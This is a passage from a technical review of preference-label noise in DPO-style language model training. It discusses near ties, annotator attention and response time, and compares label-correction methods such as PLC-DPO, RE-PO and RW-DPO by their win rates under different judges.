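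Sorting labels into correct and flipped doesn't stop the model from learning a preference from near ties, where the label is close to a coin toss. RE-PO estimates the chance that a label is correct from the margin m and the annotator's estimated reliability η. At m = 0 the margin adds no information, so that chance is η. With η = 0.9, the pull on the pair falls only from 0.50 to 0.40. Even perfect knowledge of the rewards would hardly help. At a reward gap of 0.2, it would change the chance that the label is correct from 90% to 92% if the label favours the better response, and to 88% if it favours the worse one.

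### How stable weak preferences are

In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The results also include the strength of each original preference.

| Original judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |

The difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 and comes from only ten people, so it could be chance. If nobody had switched to "about the same" and all the pairs in a group were alike, a repeat rate of 59% would mean that participants favoured one response 71% of the time, a reward gap of about 0.9. For strong preferences, the figures would be 85% and 1.7. A slight preference would then still be weak evidence, although 29 comparisons are too few to rule out that participants chose at random.

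In each of these pairs, only one response drew on the user's personal history, and a language model had selected the pairs in which this made a substantial difference. Two responses can therefore differ greatly in content and still be close in value to the user, so a filter based on text similarity would miss many near ties.

Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the clear ones, which left 291 of 821 judgements.

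### Pairs that only look close

An even split of votes doesn't prove that two responses are equally good. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In a hidden case, one response is clearly better, but seeing why takes effort that the annotator doesn't make. Xing's model is

log-odds of choosing the first response = default + attention × reward gap.

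The reward gap is the difference the annotator would see after considering everything relevant. Attention is a non-negative number that scales this gap's effect on the choice. The default covers influences such as the order or format of the responses.

With no default, annotators choose the better response 55% of the time both when the gap is 0.2 and attention is 1, and when the gap is 4 and attention is 0.05. The first pair is a near tie, while the second might contain a fluent answer with a serious hidden error. The labels depend only on the product of attention and gap, so collecting more of them can't separate the two cases. Finding out which response is better also takes many labels. When the product is 0.2, any test with an error rate of at most 5% needs more than 80 labels on the pair, and halving the attention roughly quadruples that number.

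Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, but they prefer A to C only 55% of the time because they overlook most of the difference. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first because B's advantage over C was easier to see than A's.

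Votes like these form a cycle that no single set of rewards can reproduce exactly. Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. The cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise alone would be expected to account for 2.5%. Limited attention is one possible cause, but combining votes from different users and prompts can produce the same pattern. The excess seemed largest for coding prompts but was absent for mathematics, although answers to both often take effort to check.

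A third explanation for an even split is that annotators have no view to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as a non-attitude. Annotators who paid more attention might notice a hidden difference between the responses, but they would not necessarily form a preference.

### What response time adds

The label alone can't distinguish pairs that are close from pairs whose gap is hidden. Xing suggests also using response time, and tests this on an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known.

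Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap (its size and direction), but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Response time is a weak signal for any one comparison, but annotation platforms could record it with almost no extra effort.

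It is less clear that response time would identify hidden differences in text. An annotator who skims two long answers may decide quickly because they missed the error that separates them, which would make the pair look easy. A more direct test would be to give annotators extra time, sources or help with checking facts, and see whether a clear preference emerges.

The bar experiment also recorded where people looked. Looking at one bar for one second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one full step in quality. Gaze may influence a choice or follow one that is already forming, so the association does not show that attention caused the preference.

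### PLC-DPO's three states

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds "tied" to the two states usually considered for a preference label, correct and flipped. Its method, Posterior Label Correction DPO, mixes three losses according to how well each state fits the current margin. In the paper's tests, it had the highest average win rate of the methods compared.

Like RW-DPO, the method first standardises the margin. It keeps running estimates of the margins' mean μ and standard deviation s, and computes z = (m − μ) / s. It then gives each state a score:

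- **Clean:** log(starting weight) + z / 0.55
- **Flipped:** log(starting weight) − z / 0.55
- **Tie:** log(starting weight) − |z| / 1.15

The constants are the same as in the main experiments. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, giving weights that add up to one. The loss for a clean label is the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(m), and the loss for a flipped label is −log σ(−m). The loss for a tie is log(1 + e^|m|), which grows as the margin m moves away from zero in either direction.

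Two safeguards limit the correction. Training uses plain DPO for the first 7% of steps, and then phases in the three-way mixture. A confidence gate also controls how much each pair's mixture counts:

confidence = ((largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3))^0.8.

The confidence is 0 when all three states are equally likely and 1 when one state has all the weight. At full strength, the mixture's share of the loss is 0.85 times the confidence, and plain DPO makes up the rest. As in RE-PO, no gradient flows through the weights.

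### One pair through the algorithm

Suppose a pair has a margin of 0.1, the running mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. The standardised margin is then −0.4. Cho and colleagues do not publish the starting weights, so this example uses equal weights and omits them from the scores.

| State | Score | Weight | Pull towards the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.73 | 0.148 | 0.48 |
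| Flipped | 0.73 | 0.635 | −0.52 |
| Tie | −0.35 | 0.217 | −0.52 |

The weighted pull is −0.38. The confidence is 0.53, so the mixture makes up 45% of the loss and plain DPO 55%. The final pull is 0.55 × 0.48 − 0.45 × 0.38, or about 0.09, compared with 0.48 under plain DPO.

The method has almost stopped the model from learning to prefer either response, which is a good result for a near tie. But most of the reduction comes from treating the label as flipped, because the method measures evidence relative to the average margin, and this pair's margin is close to zero but below average. If the average margin had been 1, a pair with m = 0 would have received a weight of 0.91 for flipped and 0.06 for tie.

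A pair whose margin is exactly average has z = 0, so its three weights equal the starting weights. Like a two-way correction, PLC-DPO is therefore limited to returning its prior when the margin provides no evidence. If the starting weights are equal, the confidence is also zero and the pair gets plain DPO. Plain DPO pushes a near tie in an arbitrary direction, although Cho and colleagues describe this return to it as a safe fallback.

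With equal starting weights, the tie state can never have the largest weight, because it scores at most 0 and one of the other two states always scores at least 0. After the gate, the tie loss makes up at most about 10% of a pair's total loss. A higher starting weight for ties would change this, but the average tie weights that Cho and colleagues report are all 0.10 or lower.

### How hard to push a tie towards zero

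When the margin is positive, the tie loss equals the loss for a flipped label, which is why both rows in the table show −0.52. When the margin is negative, it equals the ordinary DPO loss. In both cases, it pushes the margin towards zero at least as strongly as the ordinary DPO loss pushes on a pair whose margin is zero.

A soft label of 50% is gentler because its pull fades as the margin approaches zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers two more options, based on older statistical models that assign a probability to a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Chen and colleagues set both models so that two equally good responses tie half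 the time.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a tied pair's margin towards zero, leaving out β.

| Loss for a tied pair | m = 0.1 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO tie loss | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 50% soft label | 0.025 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.037 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Davidson | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

At m = 0.1, PLC-DPO's tie loss pushes 21 times as hard as the soft label, even though the model already scores the two responses almost equally. This could erase a small but real preference, such as the 55% in the earlier example, a margin of 0.2. It could also make the margin jump back and forth across zero, because the push changes direction abruptly there. The low weight on the tie state limits both effects. Cho and colleagues did not test a version with a 50% soft label in place of the tie loss.

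### Tests with artificial ties and human disagreement

To test the tie state, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback training pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and randomly labelled one response in each pair as chosen. They trained models with DPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO on the same data. The table shows average win rates against DPO on three benchmarks, as judged by a reward model.

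| Injected ties | RE-PO | PLC-DPO | PLC-DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8% | 58.3% | 8.3 points |
| 5% | 45.1% | 60.7% | 10.7 points |
| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% | 9.7 points |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% | 14.4 points |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% | 18.5 points |

PLC-DPO's lead grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, with a small dip at 10%. Its opponent at each level was a DPO model trained on the same ties, so the trend shows that the ties hurt PLC-DPO less than they hurt DPO, not that PLC-DPO's answers improved.

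It is doubtful that the tie state itself helps, because its weight identified ties poorly. Cho and colleagues applied a model trained on the original data to 3,567 injected ties and 8,445 unmodified pairs. The tie weight averaged 0.094 on the injected ties and 0.084 on the unmodified pairs. Its AUROC, the chance that a random injected tie scores higher than a random unmodified pair, was 0.62, where guessing would give 0.50. Some unmodified pairs were probably close too, which would lower this figure. But the weight for flipped labels identified the injected ties slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.66.

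Removing the tie state did little harm on ordinary UltraFeedback data. In single runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average win rate fell from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state cut it to 51.6%. Cho and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the data with injected ties, where the tie state should matter most.

They also applied the method to MultiPref without further training, to see whether the tie weight rises when people disagree.

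| Human judgements | Pairs | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The order is as expected, and with so many pairs the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Even for pairs that annotators mostly called ties, the method gave the tie state only a tenth of the weight on average.

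### What dropping ties loses

The simplest alternative is to leave near ties out of training. RGPO drops pairs that its annotator model labels as ties, and the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) uses ranked groups of responses and compares responses only across groups, so that near-identical ones produce no gradient.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues support dropping ties rather than training on them with plain DPO. For machine translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near tie, with the slightly higher one labelled as chosen. Adding the near ties to the training data lowered translation quality. Adding near ties also lowered the quality of summaries, where the near ties were the pairs with the smallest margins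 under an earlier DPO model.

The near ties also kept the trained model closer to the reference policy. This makes sense because the ideal margin for a 50% preference is zero, which preserves the reference policy's relative probabilities for the two responses. When Chen and colleagues labelled the pairs as ties and used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss, the model stayed close to the reference policy without the loss of quality. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a similar benefit in a reward model for generated video. The Bradley–Terry model often gave tied pairs large reward differences, while a version with explicit ties kept those differences near zero. Both approaches need tie labels, which HH-RLHF doesn't have.

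Dropping ties also removes useful evidence about bias. If two responses are equally good but one is longer, training on them as a tie teaches the model that length alone doesn't matter. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) create such pairs by changing an irrelevant feature of a chosen response while roughly preserving its content. They train on each pair with either version equally likely to be labelled as chosen.

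These ties help only when the model has a preference to unlearn. At margin m, the average pull of such a tie is ½ tanh(m/2), the same as for a 50% soft label, so it is zero at m = 0. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest margins in either direction. In their experiments, this reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random selection did. PLC-DPO does the opposite, because it takes a large margin as evidence against a tie. With equal starting weights, it gives a pair with z = 2 a tie weight of 0.005.

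Some near ties are also worth keeping because their labels are reliable. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) favours pairs with a quality difference below 0.15, to teach a model small improvements in its reasoning steps. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate enough to measure such small differences, but much riskier when each pair has only one human vote.

### What softening loses

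A soft label keeps the pair and limits how much the model can learn from it. Repeated judgements help estimate how soft the label should be. If people who slightly preferred one response pick it again 59% of the time, 0.59 is a natural soft label for those pairs.

Softening labels can count annotators' uncertainty twice, because their disagreement already appears in the labels. Suppose that annotators would choose response A 71% of the time on many similar pairs. Plain DPO would learn 71% by averaging over their labels. If softening gives the recorded response a probability of 0.59 in every pair, the average falls to 54%. Softening therefore suits a model that would otherwise memorise each label, but understates preferences in one that averages over similar pairs.

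Softening a label is more dangerous than dropping the pair when annotators have missed a difference between the answers. If they split evenly because they missed a serious error, dropping the pair teaches the model nothing about it, but a 50% soft label trains the model to favour neither the correct answer nor the wrong one.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose collecting a different kind of label. An annotator sees two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger. If preferring A to B is stronger than preferring C to D, the model should have a larger margin on the first pair. Their DPO-PoP loss is

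DPO-PoP loss = −log σ(m_strong − m_weak),

where m_weak comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, limited to between 0 and 10. If m_strong is 1 and m_weak is 0.8, the pull on the stronger pair is σ(−0.2) = 0.45, compared with 0.27 under plain DPO. The weaker pair only sets the target and gets no gradient. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing its preference on that pair.

This correction gives near ties less influence without anyone having to label them. A pair with a stronger preference than 90% of the others is the stronger one in about 90% of randomly chosen comparisons, while a pair near the bottom of the ranking seldom gets a gradient.

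A second version compares every preference with two weaker ones, so weak preferences get as much training as strong ones. The table compares the two versions for Llama-3.2-3B. Score differences in UltraFeedback determined which preference was stronger, and a reward model determined the win rates against plain DPO.

| Training | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – |
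| DPO with score differences as target margins | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random comparisons | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| DPO-PoP, equal training for weak preferences | 80.0% | 57.8% |

Giving weak preferences equal training made the model much better at predicting labels, but it wrote worse answers than the random version. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to noisy weak preferences. Its accuracy did not fall when they replaced the strength labels with random ones, so the gain may come from how the method selects pairs.

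The strength labels in these experiments came from models, not people. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared preferences drawn from a sample of 5,000. It called 7.9% of the comparisons ties, which the researchers discarded, and agreed with the UltraFeedback scores on 75% of the rest. Random DPO-PoP again had a win rate of 62%, against 57% for DPO with score differences as target margins, but its accuracy was no better than plain DPO's. Whether people can compare preferences reliably is untested, and they would have to read up to two prompts and four responses for each judgement.

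Accurate strength labels may not be essential. When Chittepu and colleagues flipped the labels at random, win rates fell as the noise increased. But when they made errors more likely for preferences of similar strength, the random version's win rate rose from 56% at the lowest noise setting to 59% at the highest. At the highest setting, even labels for two preferences whose score differences were 4 points apart would have stayed correct only 56% of the time.

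DPO-PoP also takes more computation than plain DPO. Each step takes 1.24 times as long, and with two comparisons per preference, training took 20.7 hours instead of 8.4. *ResponseRank* avoids the extra annotation by inferring preference strength from signals such as response time, but it discards ties that could have marked the smallest differences.

Neither kind of strength signal solves the problem of hidden differences. An annotator who misses a serious error will probably call the preference weak, so DPO-PoP will train little on that pair.

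## What correction does to win rates

Correcting labels should improve a model's answers, and researchers usually test this with win rates. On preference data as collected, PLC-DPO often beats plain DPO, but several other corrections only match DPO or lose to it. When researchers randomly flip some labels, the strongest corrections easily beat DPO and can even beat DPO trained without the added flips. However, much of this gain may not come from finding wrong labels, and its size depends on the judge.

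### Results on data as collected

What a win rate means depends on the opponent. A 50% win rate against plain DPO trained on the same data means that the correction made no difference. When the opponent is GPT-4 or the model before DPO, the useful number is the gap between the corrected model's win rate and plain DPO's. The table's results against GPT-4 are length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Skywork is an open reward model with 8 billion parameters.

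| Correction | Model and training data | Opponent | Judge | Plain DPO | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | Three 7–8B models, four datasets | DPO, same data | Skywork | 50% | 60.5% |
| PLC-DPO | Qwen 7B, HH-RLHF | DPO, same data | Skywork | 50% | 56.5% |
| rDPO | Qwen 7B, UltraFeedback | DPO, same data | Skywork | 50% | 47.3% |
| RE-PO (independent test) | Qwen 7B, UltraFeedback | DPO, same data | Skywork | 50% | 43.8% |
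| RE-PO (own paper) | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback prompts | GPT-4 | Language model | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| RE-PO (own paper) | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback prompts | GPT-4 | Language model | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| Reward-model relabelling | Qwen 3B, HH-RLHF | Model before DPO | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| Reward-model relabelling | Qwen 3B, TL;DR | Model before DPO | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | 60.2% |
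| RGPO | Llama 8B, MultiPref | GPT-4 | Language model | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | Qwen 7B, MultiPref | GPT-4 | Language model | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| RGPO | Llama 8B, HelpSteer2 | GPT-4 | Language model | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RGPO | Qwen 7B, HelpSteer2 | GPT-4 | Language model | 44.3% | 46.4% |

Many of these differences are small compared with the sampling error. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 5.6 percentage points with 80 test prompts, 1.8 with 805 and 1.1 with 2,000. Vicuna and MT-Bench, two test sets that recur below, have only 80 prompts each.

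### PLC-DPO's 57 comparisons

Cho and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing six corrections on 57 combinations of model, training dataset and test prompts. They included three methods not yet described. Dr. DPO guards against the worst plausible pattern of noise, γ-PO gives each pair its own target margin, and ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering of suspect pairs. The table shows average win rates against DPO trained on the same data.

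| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |

PLC-DPO's lead comes from UltraFeedback and HH-Golden. On Nectar and ORPO-mix it was about level with plain DPO, and all eight of its losses were on those two datasets. The worst was a 41.2% win rate on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts, so it could be due to chance. A separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a clearer loss, with a 45.8% win rate on 805 HH-RLHF prompts.

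rDPO takes second place only because of HH-Golden. Without that dataset, its average is 47.1%, and on UltraFeedback it lost to plain DPO in 19 of 21 comparisons. HH-Golden replaces the chosen responses in HH-RLHF with better ones, so it should contain few wrong labels. Fixing errors is therefore an unlikely reason for win rates of 74% and 79%. The rDPO loss keeps rewarding larger margins, which may simply push the model further towards the better responses. It is also unclear which method these figures describe, because the list of baselines cites the length-penalty paper by Park and colleagues as the source of rDPO.

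The 57 comparisons are less independent than they seem, because they come from only ten trained models per method. Win rates also vary by chance between training runs. When Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with three random seeds, plain DPO's win rate against one fixed DPO run averaged 46.9% on the UltraFeedback test prompts, so rDPO's 47.3% on those prompts is not clear evidence that it does harm. ROPO averaged 55.8% and PLC-DPO 54.8%, so their order on UltraFeedback is also uncertain.

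The result on HH-RLHF is important because people labelled the data. However, older models wrote the responses, and Cho and colleagues found that every method eventually made the newer Qwen model worse than it had been before preference training. The decline came later with PLC-DPO than with the other methods, so its 56.5% win rate partly measures how well it resisted poor responses rather than wrong labels.

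### Why RE-PO's results conflict

RE-PO did worse than plain DPO on Qwen 7B but better in its own paper. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) added the correction to DPO and three similar algorithms in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, an earlier version of the paper that uses a different name for the method. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 8B with each algorithm and scored each resulting model in three ways. All 24 scores rose, by 0.5 to 7 points.

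Several differences between the two set-ups could explain the conflict:

| | RE-PO's own paper | Cho and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Already tuned to follow instructions and preferences | Fine-tuned only on example conversations |
| Responses in the pairs | Sampled from the model being trained | Taken from the existing dataset |
| Parameters trained | All | A small added set (LoRA) |
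| Peak learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.00001 |

Both used β = 0.01, one epoch and batches of 64 pairs, so those settings are not the reason.

The most plausible explanation is that the two DPO baselines needed different amounts of further training. RE-PO starts by assuming that 10% of labels are flipped, so it updates the model more cautiously than plain DPO. This may help a model that DPO would otherwise overtrain, but hurt one that still needs more training. This doesn't fully explain the results, because with the same recipe RE-PO averaged a 53% win rate against DPO on the 1.5B Qwen model but 44% on the 7B model.

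RE-PO is also sensitive to its settings. The 7-point gain on Mistral came with an initial reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1. With seven other combinations, the gain was 1.6 to 4.9 points. On Arena-Hard, the three other initial reliabilities gave no gain. If Cao and colleagues chose the settings using scores on these benchmarks, the published gains are too high.

The differences in results between update rates, from 30.1% to 35.5%, may be random variation. The paper states that the reliability estimate changed only after the training epoch ended, and there was only one epoch. If so, the update rate could not have affected the model. But the paper's algorithm updates reliability after every batch, so that statement may just be wrong.

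PLC-DPO was less sensitive to its settings. Cho and colleagues retrained it on Qwen 7B with 24 combinations of settings, and every version beat plain DPO, with win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%. PLC-DPO also did better on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one, the opposite of the trend for RE-PO. All these models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so neither trend reliably predicts results for much larger models.

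### Gains on human labels

Relabelling produced one of the clearest gains in win rate on human data. For RLTHF, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed every label it contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then trained Qwen 3B with DPO on the original and relabelled versions of each dataset. Relabelling raised the win rate by 4.7 points on HH-RLHF and 0.8 points on TL;DR. With 4,000 test prompts, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.1 points, so the HH-RLHF gain is unlikely to be chance, but the TL;DR gain could easily be.

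Reversing honest labels may also raise the win rate, so this does not mean that a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were mistakes. Suppose that 70% of careful annotators prefer detailed answers to a certain kind of question. A reward model that learns this pattern will predict the opposite of the other 30%'s labels, and reversing those labels makes the preference unanimous. DPO then learns a stronger preference, which may raise the win rate.

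The full RLTHF procedure did better still, with win rates of 58.1% on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on TL;DR. Its "human" annotations came from the relabelled datasets, so its target labels were the ones that had given 55.7% and 60.2%. Its own labels matched about nine in ten of those targets, yet led to better models. Xu and colleagues credit cleaner training data. The data could also be described as more uniformly labelled, since a single reward model assigned all the labels.

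RGPO's gains over DPO are smaller. Huang and colleagues compared the two on two models, two datasets and three scores, and RGPO was ahead in ten of the twelve comparisons. Its largest loss was on Arena-Hard, where Qwen trained on MultiPref scored 77.1% with RGPO and 78.2% with DPO.

On HelpSteer2, RGPO gave both models a higher length-adjusted win rate than plain DPO, but it left the Qwen model with a lower rate than before preference training. Qwen's rate was 49.1% before training, 44.3% after DPO and 46.4% after RGPO, so the correction recovered less than half of the loss. The Llama model's rate fell from 30.3% to 28.8% with DPO and rose slightly to 31.8% with RGPO. Comparing RGPO with DPO alone therefore cannot show whether the data were worth training on.

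### Results with injected flips

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* contains the most carefully repeated test of injected label flips, with three runs per setting and 2,000 test prompts. The researchers flipped up to 30% of the UltraFeedback labels and trained a 1.5B Qwen model for two epochs. They used Skywork to compare each model with one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels.

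| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate. rDPO recovered part of the loss, while cDPO made it worse, as expected from a loss that weakens preferences the flips have already weakened. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did about equally well and stayed above 50% throughout.

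Flipped labels harm plain DPO less than a commonly quoted figure suggests. *When Human Preferences Flip*, the FA-DPO paper by Xu and colleagues, cites an earlier finding that 10% more flipped labels can reduce the win rate by 30%. In the paper's own experiments, flipping 10% of the labels lowered plain DPO's win rate by 4.1 points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 15.5 points.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO were robust to flipped labels only after the second epoch. After one epoch, flipping 30% of labels lowered RW-DPO's win rate against the same opponent from 48.8% to 31.6%, and PLC-DPO's from 48.5% to 32.6%. Both still had higher win rates than one-epoch DPO, which scored 26.4% at the highest flip rate.

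Cho and colleagues also trained a 1.5B Qwen model on data with deliberately flipped labels and tested it on the 80 Vicuna prompts. With 30% of labels flipped, the win rates against DPO trained on unflipped labels were 62% for PLC-DPO, 57% for ROPO, 39% for RE-PO and 27% for rDPO. PLC-DPO scored higher with 20% of labels flipped (71%) than with 5% (67%), more likely because the test was small than because noise helped.

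Success with added label noise does not guarantee success without it. On three test sets, a Qwen 7B model trained on Nectar with ROPO won only 26% of comparisons with plain DPO without added label flips, but 69% with 30% of labels flipped. In each case, DPO was trained on the same labels as ROPO, so part of the change comes from DPO getting worse. A developer who doesn't know the noise rate can't tell from the 69% result whether ROPO will help or do serious harm.

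Random flips are also easier to overcome than many human errors. They only weaken a preference, so a method can succeed by strengthening whatever pattern most labels support. Doing so would also strengthen any mistake that annotators share.

PLC-DPO had trouble even identifying flipped labels when Cho and colleagues concentrated them on hard pairs. With 5% of labels flipped, the method gave the flipped labels an average weight of 0.07 for being wrong, compared with 0.28 for the others, so it treated the wrong labels as more reliable. It gave flipped labels the higher weight only at a flip rate of 30%. Cho and colleagues do not report win rates for these models, so the effect on the models' answers is unknown.

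### How a correction can beat clean labels

A model trained on partly flipped labels could beat one trained on the originals, perhaps because the original labels already contained errors. Cho and colleagues found that Skywork's preferences differed from 22.9% of GPT-4's labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. PLC-DPO tended to give the disputed labels a higher flip weight, with an AUROC of 0.78. Correction could therefore help by repairing some of GPT-4's errors, which would also explain why PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat DPO when no flips had been added.

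The ranking accuracy results suggest that this explanation may be incomplete. The next table shows win rates from the two-epoch experiment beside accuracy on held-out pairs with their original labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO: win rate | DPO: accuracy | RW-DPO: win rate | RW-DPO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 52.8% | 65.1% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 64.8% | 53.7% | 63.4% |
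| 30% | 34.5% | 65.3% | 55.1% | 61.2% |

RW-DPO's accuracy keeps falling as flips increase, while its win rate holds steady or rises. Correcting GPT-4's mistakes could slightly reduce measured accuracy, because the test counts GPT-4's labels as correct, but that doesn't explain this pattern. RW-DPO seems to learn less about which response is better, and the judge either doesn't detect this or rewards something else. FA-DPO's large lead in ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its answers would be better.

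A second explanation is that the corrections make the model learn its main preferences more strongly. A second epoch of training helped a lot in this set-up, since DPO after one epoch won only 37.8% of comparisons with DPO after two. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both reduce the influence of labels that contradict the model. The remaining labels are more consistent with each other, so margins can grow faster. On unflipped labels, RW-DPO after one epoch won 48.8% of comparisons with DPO after two, almost matching it.

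This would also explain the results for plain DPO. Its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points when 30% of labels were flipped, but its win rate fell by 15.5 points. Random flips weakened its preferences much more than they changed its rankings, as in Wu's experiment with reward models.

If PLC-DPO works by repairing flipped labels, its correction should fall mainly on them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* found that, after training, flipped and intact labels received almost the same correction. RW-DPO was more selective, but even with 30% of labels flipped, only 51% of its correction fell on the flipped ones. By the end of training, however, the model may have memorised many of the flipped labels and so no longer contradicted them. Cho and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found a clearer difference. When 20% of labels were flipped, the average flip weight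 was 0.47 for flipped labels and 0.20 for the rest.

A fair test would train plain DPO for longer, or with a smaller β, until it had moved as far from the reference policy as the corrected model. If the two models then won equally often, stronger training would be enough to explain the gain. Neither paper reports this comparison. Cho and colleagues tested a version of PLC-DPO that only rescales the margins. It averaged a 51.2% win rate against DPO, compared with 59.0% for the full method. Reducing the weight of uncertain pairs without reversing any gave 53.4%. PLC-DPO therefore does more than rescale margins, but these results don't show whether training DPO for longer would match it.

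### A second judge

Most of the evidence for PLC-DPO and RW-DPO comes from a single judge, Skywork. Cho and colleagues checked their results for Qwen 7B trained on UltraFeedback by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 answers that Skywork had judged, and all 80 from Vicuna. The table shows win rates against plain DPO.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2: Skywork | AlpacaEval 2: Claude | Vicuna: Skywork | Vicuna: Claude |
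|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 48.8% | 51.0% | 55.0% | 48.8% |
| γ-PO | 51.4% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| ROPO | 58.9% | 56.5% | 71.9% | 55.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 61.4% | 56.8% | 76.9% | 61.3% |

PLC-DPO and ROPO beat plain DPO under both judges, so the improvement is not specific to Skywork, but it was much smaller under Claude. On Vicuna, where both judges were given the same answers, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO fell from 27 points under Skywork to 11 under Claude. On AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO and ROPO finished within 0.3 points of each other, a difference of half a prompt. Claude's scores for individual answers were also nearly identical, at 5.80 out of 10 for PLC-DPO and 5.79 for ROPO, compared with 5.59 for DPO.

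This check used only 200 and 80 prompts, too few to rank the two methods. It also did not include RE-PO, the 1.5B models or the injected flips, so it is unknown whether Claude would also prefer a model trained by RW-DPO on flipped labels to one trained by plain DPO on the original labels. Judges can disagree widely about the size of a gain, as they did with Causal DPO.

A second judge helps less if both judges share a bias with the labels. For example, GPT-4, Skywork and Claude might all favour long or confident answers. A correction that made the model exaggerate those features could then raise the model's win rate under every judge while lowering its ranking accuracy, which is the pattern in the RW-DPO results. Measuring the length and factual accuracy of the answers would help test this.

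The same problem can hide a useful correction. If BA-DPO removes a preference for length that the developer considers a bias, a judge with that bias may prefer the uncorrected model's longer answers. The corrected model's win rate would then fall even though the correction worked as intended.

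## When correction removes minority and user-specific preferences

A correction can also raise the win rate by erasing a preference that some people hold firmly. If the judge shares the majority's taste, the higher win rate will make the correction look like an improvement even though it removed that preference.

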